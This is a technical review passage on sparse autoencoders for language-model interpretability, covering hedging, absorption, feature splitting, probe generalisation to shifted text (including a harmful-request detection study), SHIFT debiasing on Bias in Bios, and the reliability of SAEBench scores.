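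We can check the second row by hand. Concept 1 appears in 25% of inputs, and concept 2 appears in a fifth of those. Without the penalty and the offsets, the direction that minimises the squared error is proportional to a₁ + 0.24a₂. This agrees with the trained SAE, whose feature was about a quarter as similar to concept 2 as to concept 1.

If concept 2 then appears alone, this feature responds at 0.23 although concept 1 is absent. A threshold would filter out one such false reading, but a real feature may mix in many concepts, and a new combination can contain several of them.

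The case in the last row of the table causes missed detections instead. Suppose a feature for cooking contains −0.25 of chemistry and −0.25 of law, because recipes seldom involve either. For a text about all three subjects, each at strength 1, the cooking feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. These weights are invented, but the same mechanism suppressed concept 1 in the three-concept example. In that example, the encoder needed a negative weight because there were too few dimensions. Here the negative weights arise because there are too few features, and they also affect the dictionary.

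Giving the toy SAE a second feature solved the problem, whether the correlation was positive or negative, but real SAEs probably never have enough features. To measure hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old features' directions changed along the new ones more than expected by chance. Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs but still present at 65,536 features, the largest size they tested.

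Wider SAEs hedge less but absorb more. The nested groups in Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so hedging increases. In a toy problem with one general and three specific concepts, the two errors nearly cancelled when Chanin and colleagues weighted the inner group's loss at 0.25. When the three specific concepts were not equally common, no single weight removed both errors.

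### One concept spread over several features

A sparse autoencoder can also make the opposite error and split one concept among several features. In the colour and shape example, a dictionary of pairs has no single feature for red and divides it between "red triangle" and "red circle". A probe for red trained only on triangles could then learn to use the "red triangle" feature and miss red circles.

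Mencattini and colleagues report that splitting also occurs in image models, but for a different reason. These models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. An SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favour one feature that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered parts of it. The resulting feature maps have holes inside objects, and neighbouring patches of the same region activate different features.

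The paper's title therefore refers to independence between neighbouring patches, not between different concepts within one activation. The finding is compatible with the evidence on merging, since an SAE could merge grass with cows and also split grass across several features.

Mencattini and colleagues' remedy, SPATIAL-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from neighbouring patches, and a local part that accounts for the rest. On synthetic images, it had a higher MCC than a standard SAE in every Top-K comparison and 85.7% of ReLU comparisons. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the best Top-K feature for each labelled class reached 65.4% of a linear probe's F1 score on average, up from 57.5%. Reconstruction got worse in most cases.

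The main experiments withhold no combinations of concepts. A new combination could be hard for the smooth part, which is computed without using the patch itself. If a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar setting, neighbouring patches may poorly predict the patches at the object's edges, and the local part has to capture what the smooth part misses.

### What variety of data would separate the concepts

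Hillar and Sommer (2011) ask the general question of when dictionary learning can uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples. *A Testable Theory* gives two answers, one much more demanding than the other.

The uniqueness result described earlier requires inputs for every possible set of K concepts, where K is the largest number of concepts active at once. Within each set, the concepts' strengths must vary enough for the inputs to fill out the whole space those concepts span. With 100 concepts and 10 active at a time, there are about 17 trillion such sets, more than any real dataset could cover.

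The second result guarantees only approximate recovery of the most common concepts, but its condition on combinations is much weaker. For any two concepts, each must appear without the other in at least a fixed fraction of the inputs that contain it. With 100 concepts, this condition covers 4,950 pairs. The theorem also requires every input to have exactly K active concepts, with strengths that vary smoothly.

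The milder condition doesn't require two concepts ever to appear together. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic data, concepts 1 and 70 satisfy it even though no training input contains both. An SAE can therefore learn the right dictionary without seeing two concepts together, although its encoder may still make errors when they do appear together. Christmas and winter fail the condition if Christmas appears only in winter, and the SAE may then learn the wrong dictionary.

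However, the guarantee applies only when the dictionary and codes have a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. If there is a feature for every concept, the best possible error is zero, so the guarantee requires an error of exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem implies that a one-step encoder can't achieve this in general. The guarantee therefore suits per-sample methods better than full-size SAEs.

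*A Testable Theory* extends the result to hierarchies, where a specific concept always brings a general one with it. There the guarantee covers when features are active, but it no longer covers their directions. The reason is that, for any c of at least zero,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + cz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − ca₁).

The right-hand side describes another dictionary, whose features are active on exactly the same training inputs as the true ones. But when concept 2 appears without concept 1, the second dictionary needs feature 1 at strength cz₂ to rebuild the activation, which falsely indicates that the general concept is present. We can't rule this dictionary out using training inputs alone, so we can infer little from the guarantee about new combinations within a hierarchy.

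Pairs of inputs that differ in a known way provide stronger evidence. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) studies how concepts change between inputs and distinguishes two degrees of success. At best, a method recovers the concept directions up to their order and scale, so each learned direction changes one concept. If it recovers them only up to an unknown linear mixture, pushing an activation along one learned direction may change every concept.

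Separating merged concepts requires, for each concept, pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept. For Christmas, a pair could be two texts about winter that are identical except that one mentions Christmas. For winter, someone would have to write pairs in which only winter changes, including a Christmas text without winter if none exists.

### Masking words to break up familiar combinations

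Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, try to create some of this variety automatically. They give each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text a 30% chance of being replaced with "...". They then run the altered text through the unchanged language model and train the SAE on the resulting activations with its usual loss.

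The Matryoshka SAEs have 4,096 features and were trained on 500 million tokens, using activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows their absorption scores, where a higher score means less absorption.

| Active features per token | Pythia, no masking | Pythia, masking | Gemma, no masking | Gemma, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
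| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking reduced absorption at every sparsity level for Pythia but increased it for Gemma at the two highest numbers of active features. Across absorption and the paper's four other measures, which include reconstruction and probe accuracy, masking improved 14 of 20 scores for Pythia and 10 of 20 for Gemma over four sparsity levels. Those counts don't support the paper's claim of consistent improvement across all metrics, and its tables don't show how much the scores vary across training runs. With 20 active features, masking raised the average AUC on eight shifted text datasets by 1.48 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, though probes on raw activations still did better.

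Masking may not reduce absorption for the reason the paper gives, that it stops concepts from always occurring together. The benchmark measures absorption with the first-letter task. "Short" and "starts with S" belong to the same token, so masking removes both or neither. Some other effect of masking must explain at least part of the improvement.

The mechanism is more plausible when the concepts appear in different words. If one word signals Christmas and another signals winter, masking hides exactly one of them 42% of the time. But the language model may still infer winter from the word "Christmas", and then the activation contains both concepts.

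Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't test a withheld combination, and their method is poorly suited to combinations missing from the training text, because masking can remove a concept from a text but can't add one. Masking might give an SAE examples of Christmas without winter, but if the training text never mentions Christmas and July together, the masked text won't either.

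## Testing language-model features on shifted text

Researchers can't check an SAE's codes against the true concepts in a real language model, so they usually train a probe on the codes for one kind of text and test it on another. Three studies from 2025 provide much of the evidence cited for the claim that SAE features generalise badly. All three used a finished language model and SAEs already trained on general text, and withheld the shifted examples from both the probe and the procedure that picks its features. The third study also varied the SAE's training data.

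### Eight shifted datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each text, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B and encoded it with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Eight of the tasks also had shifted test sets of 300 examples each.

| Task | What changes in the test |
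|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room", "social security" or "control group"? (three tasks) | The language of the text |
| Is a historical figure male, American or a politician? (three tasks) | The form of the names, or cartoon characters replace the historical figures |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | A more extreme version from GLUE-X, an existing benchmark |
| Does one text follow logically from another? | A more extreme version from GLUE-X |

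The SAE has about 131,000 features, far more than a probe for one task should need. The researchers therefore score each feature j on the training texts by

|average hⱼ on positive examples − average hⱼ on negative examples|

and keep the k features with the highest scores. A logistic regression then learns from those features alone. Its rival is a logistic regression on the whole activation.

This score depends on both how large a feature's values are and how well it separates the classes. Suppose one feature equals 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one. It separates them perfectly and scores 1. Another feature equals 50 on 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, and 0 otherwise. It is only slightly better than chance but scores 10. Both features are probably selected when k is large, but the better one may not be when k is small.

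On the shifted tests, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues single out "living room", politicians and logical entailment as tasks where the SAE probes did poorly.

Even on unshifted text, SAE probes beat probes on raw activations on only 2.2% of datasets. The researchers also used validation scores to choose between SAE probes and five kinds of probe on raw activations. This selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. As with the synthetic data, only a further drop from the ordinary test to the shifted one can count as a failure to generalise.

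The choice of SAE may have widened the gap. SAEs with more active features per token generally gave better probes, but for the shifted tests the researchers used one that averages 114, because the website Neuronpedia had descriptions of its features. Gemma Scope includes another SAE of the same width that averages 193.

### A "living room" feature that works only in English

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results. The probes might rely on features unrelated to the task, or on relevant features that stop working after the shift.

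To test the first explanation, the researchers took the top eight features for each of the three tasks and had one language model describe them. Another model ranked the descriptions by relevance, and the researchers retrained the probe on only the highest-ranked features. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment, but apparently lowered it by 0.077 for politicians. The paper reports the politicians result as an increase in its main text, but it also says that the task needs all eight features, and an appendix lists it as the task where pruning failed.

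These gains are much smaller than the drop the shift causes. The individual features for "living room", a task whose shifted test is in French, show why.

| Feature description, shortened | Relevance rank | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
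| Locations within a house | 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Travel and attractions | 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms, such as computer parts | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory materials | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The feature for laboratory materials has the highest AUC in French, but this probably means little. With 300 examples split evenly between the classes, an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.64 could easily be noise. None of the eight features works well in French, and dropping the irrelevant ones can't fix that.

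The researchers then translated "living room" into 15 languages. The top feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. This supports the second explanation, since the feature is relevant but tied to English.

Of the eight shifts, translation comes closest to a new combination of familiar concepts, here "living room" and French. A feature that responds to living rooms only in English divides the concept by language, much as separate features for "red triangle" and "red circle" divide the concept of red by shape. The same SAE may have another feature for the French phrase, but if that feature is zero on every English text, its score is zero and it is left out of the probe. The result therefore doesn't show whether the SAE loses the concept in French or represents it with a different feature.

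Translation also changes nearly every word in a text, and the probe's training data for this task was in English, so French itself is new to the probe. In a strict compositional test, the training data would include French texts on other topics.

The training data for the grammar task may also contain many wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models label 1,000 sentences from CoLA, the source of that data, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. A probe trained on CoLA may do badly on a shifted test partly because some of its training labels were wrong.

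SAE features can transfer well to other languages. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, cite an earlier study that found this in some settings with classifiers for text about biological weapons. They add that classifying such text depends mostly on vocabulary, so they chose a more abstract task for their own study.

### Features for answerable questions

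Heindrich and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, to find the single features that best predicted answerability. They then fitted a slope and an offset for each feature and tested these one-feature probes on other datasets.

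| Dataset | Test examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | 1,800 | The passage lacks the answer |
| IDK | 484 | The passage lacks the answer |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes-or-no question comes with the passage for a similar question |
| Equation | 2,000 | The final equation contains a variable with no given value |
| Celebrity | 600 | The question asks the age of a made-up person |

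On SQuAD, the best features at layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe on the whole activation. Neither approach was consistently better on the other datasets. A few of the top features matched the linear probe on IDK, and both the probe and several features did well on equations. A few features did well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ.

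A low score on the celebrity dataset is not necessarily a failure to generalise, because the labelling rule changes. A typical passage says only that someone read an article about a certain actor, and the question asks for the actor's age. The passage doesn't give the age, so by SQuAD's rule every question in this dataset is unanswerable. The celebrity labels instead depend on whether the person is famous. A probe that had learned SQuAD's rule perfectly would give every question the same label and score 50% if the classes are balanced.

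Useful features existed for the other kinds of question. When Heindrich and colleagues selected and tested features within each dataset, the best single feature exceeded 80% accuracy on every dataset. But at layer 20, the features that worked for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones selected on SQuAD. The researchers conclude that the standard search can miss good features even when the SAE contains them. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the shifted datasets.

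An SAE feature's value is usually read after the encoder's threshold, but the main results here use the value before it. That value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus an offset, so each one-feature probe is a linear probe whose direction comes from SAE training. The thresholds therefore can't explain the failures in the main results. Fewer features were useful when read after the threshold, but the overall results were the same.

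The linear probes were also unstable. When Heindrich and colleagues trained them on ten different samples of SQuAD, accuracy on the shifted datasets varied strongly from one sample to the next. Rewording the prompt in five ways did not affect either kind of probe, so it takes a larger change than rewording to make them fail.

The researchers acknowledge that they used simple methods to train their SAE probes and tested only Gemma 2. They tried SAEs for a Llama model but found no features that predicted answerability well enough to test.

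### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs. They trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests.

Some of the harmful prompts include a jailbreak, extra text meant to trick the model into complying. Other prompts contain harmful text inside a harmless request, such as a request to count the words in that text. The label depends on what the user wants, not on whether the model complies.

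| | Training and ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), harmless prompts that look toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including a role play and a string of text found by an automated attack | Two others |
| Harmless requests about harmful text | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms |

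The researchers used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both the in-distribution (ID) and OOD tests. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on the ID test, but did clearly worse on the OOD test.

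The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any conversations that the model had produced. Smith and colleagues suspected that this hurt the SAEs' performance, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so part of the failure came from missing training data. The other two studies could not have shown this because neither included further SAE training on text closer to the task.

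Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's chat data made no significant further difference, so the remaining half of the gap doesn't seem to come from the SAE's unfamiliarity with those prompts. This result doesn't rule out an effect from unfamiliarity with the OOD prompts, which come from other sources.

The design could become a compositional test with little new data. Currently, the jailbreaks and harmless requests in the OOD test never occur in the probe's training data, and the test data also comes from different sources. A compositional version would train the probe on every jailbreak and every harmful topic but hold out certain pairs of them for the test.

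Smith and colleagues also note that their comparison may be biased against SAEs. SAE features had helped them notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They removed these differences beforehand, which may have helped the linear probes by taking away a misleading cue. They think they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

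The linear probe's near-perfect score also doesn't show how robust such probes are in general. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on Gemini's activations from short prompts were fragile on long inputs, and Heindrich and colleagues' linear probes changed with the training sample.

### Information lost in the reconstruction

An SAE may do badly on shifted text because it discards information that the probe needs. Smith and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On the OOD test, these probes did significantly worse than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstruction probes could draw on any number of features, so choosing only a few features can't fully explain the SAE probes' poor results.

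To see what such a probe loses, write the activation as the reconstruction plus an error, y = ŷ + r. A linear probe with weights b then reads

⟨b, y⟩ = ⟨b, ŷ⟩ + ⟨b, r⟩.

A probe on the reconstruction cannot use the last term, which can matter even if r is small. Suppose an activation has length 10, and one concept contributes a component of length 1 perpendicular to everything else. An SAE that omits only that component still accounts for 99% of the activation's squared length, but a probe on its reconstruction cannot detect the concept.

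Training can favour leaving out rare concepts. If a concept appears at strength 1 in one token out of 10,000, giving it a feature reduces the average squared error by at most 0.0001. When the number of features is limited, a feature for something more common reduces the loss more. Chat data presumably contains more of the concepts that matter for harmful requests, which would explain why further training on it helped.

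Lost information can't be the full explanation, however, because the 20-feature probes did well on the ID test. The codes probably kept other cues that correlated with harmful intent in the training data, such as the typical subjects of HarmBench prompts. A probe can use these cues until the data sources change. If so, the SAE would have lost the information before the shift, but the loss would show up only afterwards.

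SAEs that recover concepts poorly in general could produce the same pattern. In a test on synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study of 113 tasks, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

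Recombination can itself cause an SAE to lose information. In the three-concept example, the larger SAE mapped the new pair onto familiar pairs and so lost information about the new one. To tell whether recombination caused a loss, we would need to compare reconstructions of familiar and new combinations of the same concepts. The DeepMind test doesn't allow this comparison because it changes the sources, the jailbreaks and the harmless requests all at once.

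Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a different objection in a discussion of the DeepMind report. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not specific to SAEs. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the report, replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but such a large gap suggests the SAE lacks the right concepts. He left open whether harmful intent is a true concept for the model.

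The synthetic experiments help narrow this disagreement. In them, probes on the oracle's codes handled new combinations much better than linear probes on activations, so correct codes can help a lot, at least when the label depends on a single concept. Harmful intent may instead depend on many concepts and how they relate, so a probe limited to 20 correct features could still fail. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

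### Sparse coding on Gemma and Pythia

If the SAE loses information, a better way of finding codes might keep more of it. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B compares the SAE with DL-FISTA on real activations. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | DL-FISTA | Top-K SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 96.96 | 95.71 | 96.86 |
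| Biographies, set 2 | 95.53 | 93.55 | 95.28 |
| Biographies, set 3 | 93.47 | 92.21 | 93.11 |
| Amazon reviews | 91.89 | 89.65 | 91.55 |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 96.97 | 95.45 | 96.80 |
| GitHub code | 96.71 | 96.33 | 96.83 |
| AG News | 94.93 | 94.62 | 94.55 |
| Europarl | 99.87 | 99.50 | 99.94 |
| Mean | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

DL-FISTA's clearest advantage is over the SAE, which it beats by more than a percentage point on the biographies and reviews. It beats the raw activations by an average of 0.17 points, or about two more correct answers per thousand texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that SAE codes never do better than raw activations, but the SAE is ahead by 0.07 points on AG News, a difference too small to matter.

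On Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, DL-FISTA scored 92.38%, and both the SAE and the raw activations scored 92.21%. DL-FISTA's lead over the raw activations is again 0.17 points, but its lead over the SAE has shrunk to the same amount. The researchers trained 2,048 features for this model on only 50,000 tokens, compared with the 406 million that O'Neill and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small. Because there was so little training data, the near-tie between DL-FISTA and the SAE is weak evidence of how good either method could become.

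Neither experiment involves a shift, so despite the near-equal scores, there could be a large difference on new combinations or none.

### The missing language benchmark

Barin-Pacela and colleagues leave building a language benchmark with withheld combinations of concepts to future work, and the three studies of shifted text don't provide one. Their tests mostly introduce material that was absent from the probe's training data, such as French, cartoon characters, equations or another jailbreak. These are mainly covariate shifts, though the celebrity test also changes the labelling rule. The results are good evidence that probes on SAE features can be fragile, but they don't show that new combinations of familiar concepts cause the failures.

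The "living room" task could be adapted to test recombination directly. The probe would be trained on English texts with and without the phrase, but on French texts only without it. It would then be tested on French texts, half of them containing the phrase. The training data would therefore include both the phrase and French, but never the two together.

In this split, no French training text contains the phrase, so French perfectly predicts its absence. A probe could therefore learn to answer "no" for any French text, even if the SAE's codes were correct. The same problem appeared in the synthetic data. Making French texts rare in training would reduce this effect but not remove it.

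A second probe would serve as a control. Its training data would have the same size and share of positive examples, but some of the French texts would contain the phrase. Both probes would be tested on the same French texts, so the difference between their scores would measure how much the missing combination lowers the first probe's score, including through the misleading association. Differences in the difficulty of French texts would largely cancel out.

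Researchers could run both probes on SAE codes and on raw activations to see whether the SAE makes that drop in performance larger. If it does, the cause could still be a feature that works only in English, so they would also need to look for French features that the probe did not use.

These tests withhold the combination only from the probe. To withhold it from the SAE, researchers would have to remove French mentions of living rooms from the SAE's training text and retrain it. Searching for one phrase would miss texts that describe a living room without naming it. Researchers could leave the language model unchanged, since removing the combination from its training text too would add another possible cause of any failure.

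## Separating profession from gender in biographies

One well-known experiment on real text does withhold combinations of familiar concepts, but only from the classifier. It uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on two combinations of profession and gender and tested it on all four.

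### Two of the four combinations

The training set contains only male professors and female nurses. The test set contains equal numbers of all four groups.

| | Professor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Training and test | Test only |
| Female | Test only | Training and test |

The classifier is supposed to predict profession, but gender fits the training labels just as well. A classifier that learned only gender would be right about every male professor and female nurse in the test and wrong about every female professor and male nurse. Its accuracy would be 50% overall, the same as guessing, and 0% on the worst of the four groups. Scored against the gender labels, the same predictions would be 100% accurate.

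Marks and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to activations from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, averaged over each biography's tokens. It was 61.9% accurate on profession and 87.4% accurate on gender. These two figures are enough to work out how it did on familiar and new combinations. For a male professor or a female nurse, a prediction is right about both labels or wrong about both. For a male nurse or a female professor, it is right about exactly one. If P and G are the two accuracies in per cent, then

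accuracy on familiar combinations = P + G − 50  
accuracy on new combinations = P − G + 50.

The classifier was therefore 99.3% accurate on familiar combinations and 24.5% accurate on new ones, far worse than guessing.

### How SHIFT edits the classifier

Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to correct such a classifier without any examples of the missing combinations. It has four steps:

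1. Estimate how much the classifier relies on each SAE feature.
2. Have a person judge whether each important feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the language model processes a biography.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

Marks and colleagues first estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if a feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they multiply each feature's strength by the loss's sensitivity to it, which they measure at ten points between the actual strength and zero.

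This procedure found 67 important features, from SAEs at the embedding and in every layer. For each feature, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. They kept others, such as one that responds to "nurse" and "RN".

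The SAEs only edit the language model's activations here. The classifier still takes those activations as input, and the edits don't change the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

The table gives the test results in per cent. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
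| No editing | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Similarity to keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Remove 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Remove 55 features, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Train on all four combinations | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

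The keyword method gives the classifier only the similarities between a biography's activation and those of 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". The next-to-last two methods use gender labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't have, to choose what to remove.

SHIFT raised accuracy on the new combinations by 60 points and lowered it on the familiar ones by about 7 points. Retraining recovered some of that loss and also raised accuracy on the new combinations. It could have brought the gender shortcut back, because any gender information left in the activations still predicts the training labels perfectly. The rise in accuracy suggests that the editing had removed most of the gender information the classifier could use.

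If the four groups are equally large, the table's average of 84.2% on the new combinations and its worst-group accuracy of 62.9% can't both be right. If one new group scored 62.9%, the other would have to score above 100%, and the familiar groups can't account for the figure either. SHIFT's apparent 13-point lead in worst-group accuracy over features chosen with labels is therefore unreliable.

### How much of the work the person does

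No analysis of the training labels could have shown which features SHIFT should remove, because a feature for "female" and a feature for "nurse" predict those labels equally well. In SHIFT, a person supplies the information that gender is irrelevant. Marks and colleagues got the same profession accuracy when they used gender labels instead of human judgement, so the person can be replaced, but only by another source of the same information.

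The SAE helps by providing parts that a person can recognise and remove separately. Removing 55 neurons left accuracy on the new combinations at only 52.3%, even though gender labels were used to choose them. The researchers also gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons, because almost none of the neurons could be interpreted. Human raters gave the important SAE features in this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters came from an online community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

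Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. This experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because the researchers judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the shortcut. Someone who didn't know might have kept a feature for "she" or removed one for medical vocabulary.

If the person does know the shortcut, simpler methods may be enough. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing only the 10 features at the embedding, before the model has combined any words, gave 85.6% accuracy. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group was much lower (58.5% against 72.3%). Removing features for individual words was therefore enough to get most of the benefit.

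The post also describes a method without an SAE, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trains a new classifier on the edited text. This classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, slightly above SHIFT with retraining, but it used an earlier layer of the model. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached only 86.5%, which was below SHIFT.

The post concludes that this dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, which is a fair reading of these results. Gender in a biography is mostly visible in a few words. A harder test would use a shortcut that no list of words captures, such as the difference between a correct answer and one that merely pleases the user.

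### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, replaced the person with an automatic rule. Their *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) score starts with a classifier trained on two perfectly linked attributes, such as profession and gender. The test uses gender labels to find the N features most associated with gender, sets them to zero and measures profession accuracy on balanced data without retraining. The score is

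SCR = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased)

where A_biased is the accuracy before editing, A_edited the accuracy afterwards, and A_unbiased the accuracy of a classifier trained on data without the link. A score of 1 means that editing recovered all the lost accuracy, and 0 means that it recovered none. Applied to the original SHIFT experiment, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

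Scores on the benchmark are usually much lower. For one widely used SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, removing 10 features gives a score of about 0.17 and removing 500 gives about 0.35. The original experiment isn't directly comparable, since it edited a different model in many places at once and had a person choose the features. Still, the low scores suggest that the experiment's success doesn't carry over to any single SAE with a simple rule for choosing features.

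Karvonen and colleagues set features to zero because this is a demanding test. It removes a concept only if nearly all the features that carry it are zeroed, whereas pushing a few features to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even if many others also represent the concept. A poor score can also come from information that the SAE never captured. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses the SCR score, adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after zeroing features, so any trace of gender in that error survives the edit.

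The rule for choosing features also matters. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two rules on Gemma 2 9B. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better against bias related to education. A low SCR score may therefore result from a poor choice of features from a good SAE.

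SAEBench's second score based on SHIFT, *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), needs no linked attributes. It trains one probe for each class, such as each of four professions, and finds the N features that matter most to each probe. If Dᵢⱼ is the drop in probe j's accuracy after zeroing the features for class i, then

TPP = average of Dᵢᵢ − average of Dᵢⱼ over all j other than i.

For example, if removing the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 points each, that class contributes 0.15 to the score. A high score means different classes depend on different features. TPP doesn't hold out any combinations of concepts, so it measures only whether an SAE separates concepts.

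Karvonen and colleagues found that most types of SAE got worse on SCR as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that larger SAEs split a concept over more features, so removing a fixed number of features leaves more of the concept behind. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size and did best on both scores. Their advantage on SCR appeared on Gemma 2 2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M.

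### The audit of both scores

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, tested six of the benchmark's measures, including SCR and TPP. He advised against using SCR or TPP.

The first check was to run each test five times on the 65,000-feature SAE mentioned above. With 10 features removed, SCR averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

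The second check tracked the SCR and TPP scores of four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. A sensible measure should improve as an SAE learns, but both scores fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more features. When the tests removed 10 features, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR fell for two.

For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where the true concepts are known. The table compares each score's ranking of the SAEs with a ranking by how closely their dictionaries matched the true directions. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative value means that better dictionaries tended to score lower.

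| Features removed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true direction and strength for every concept it covered. With 10 features removed, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

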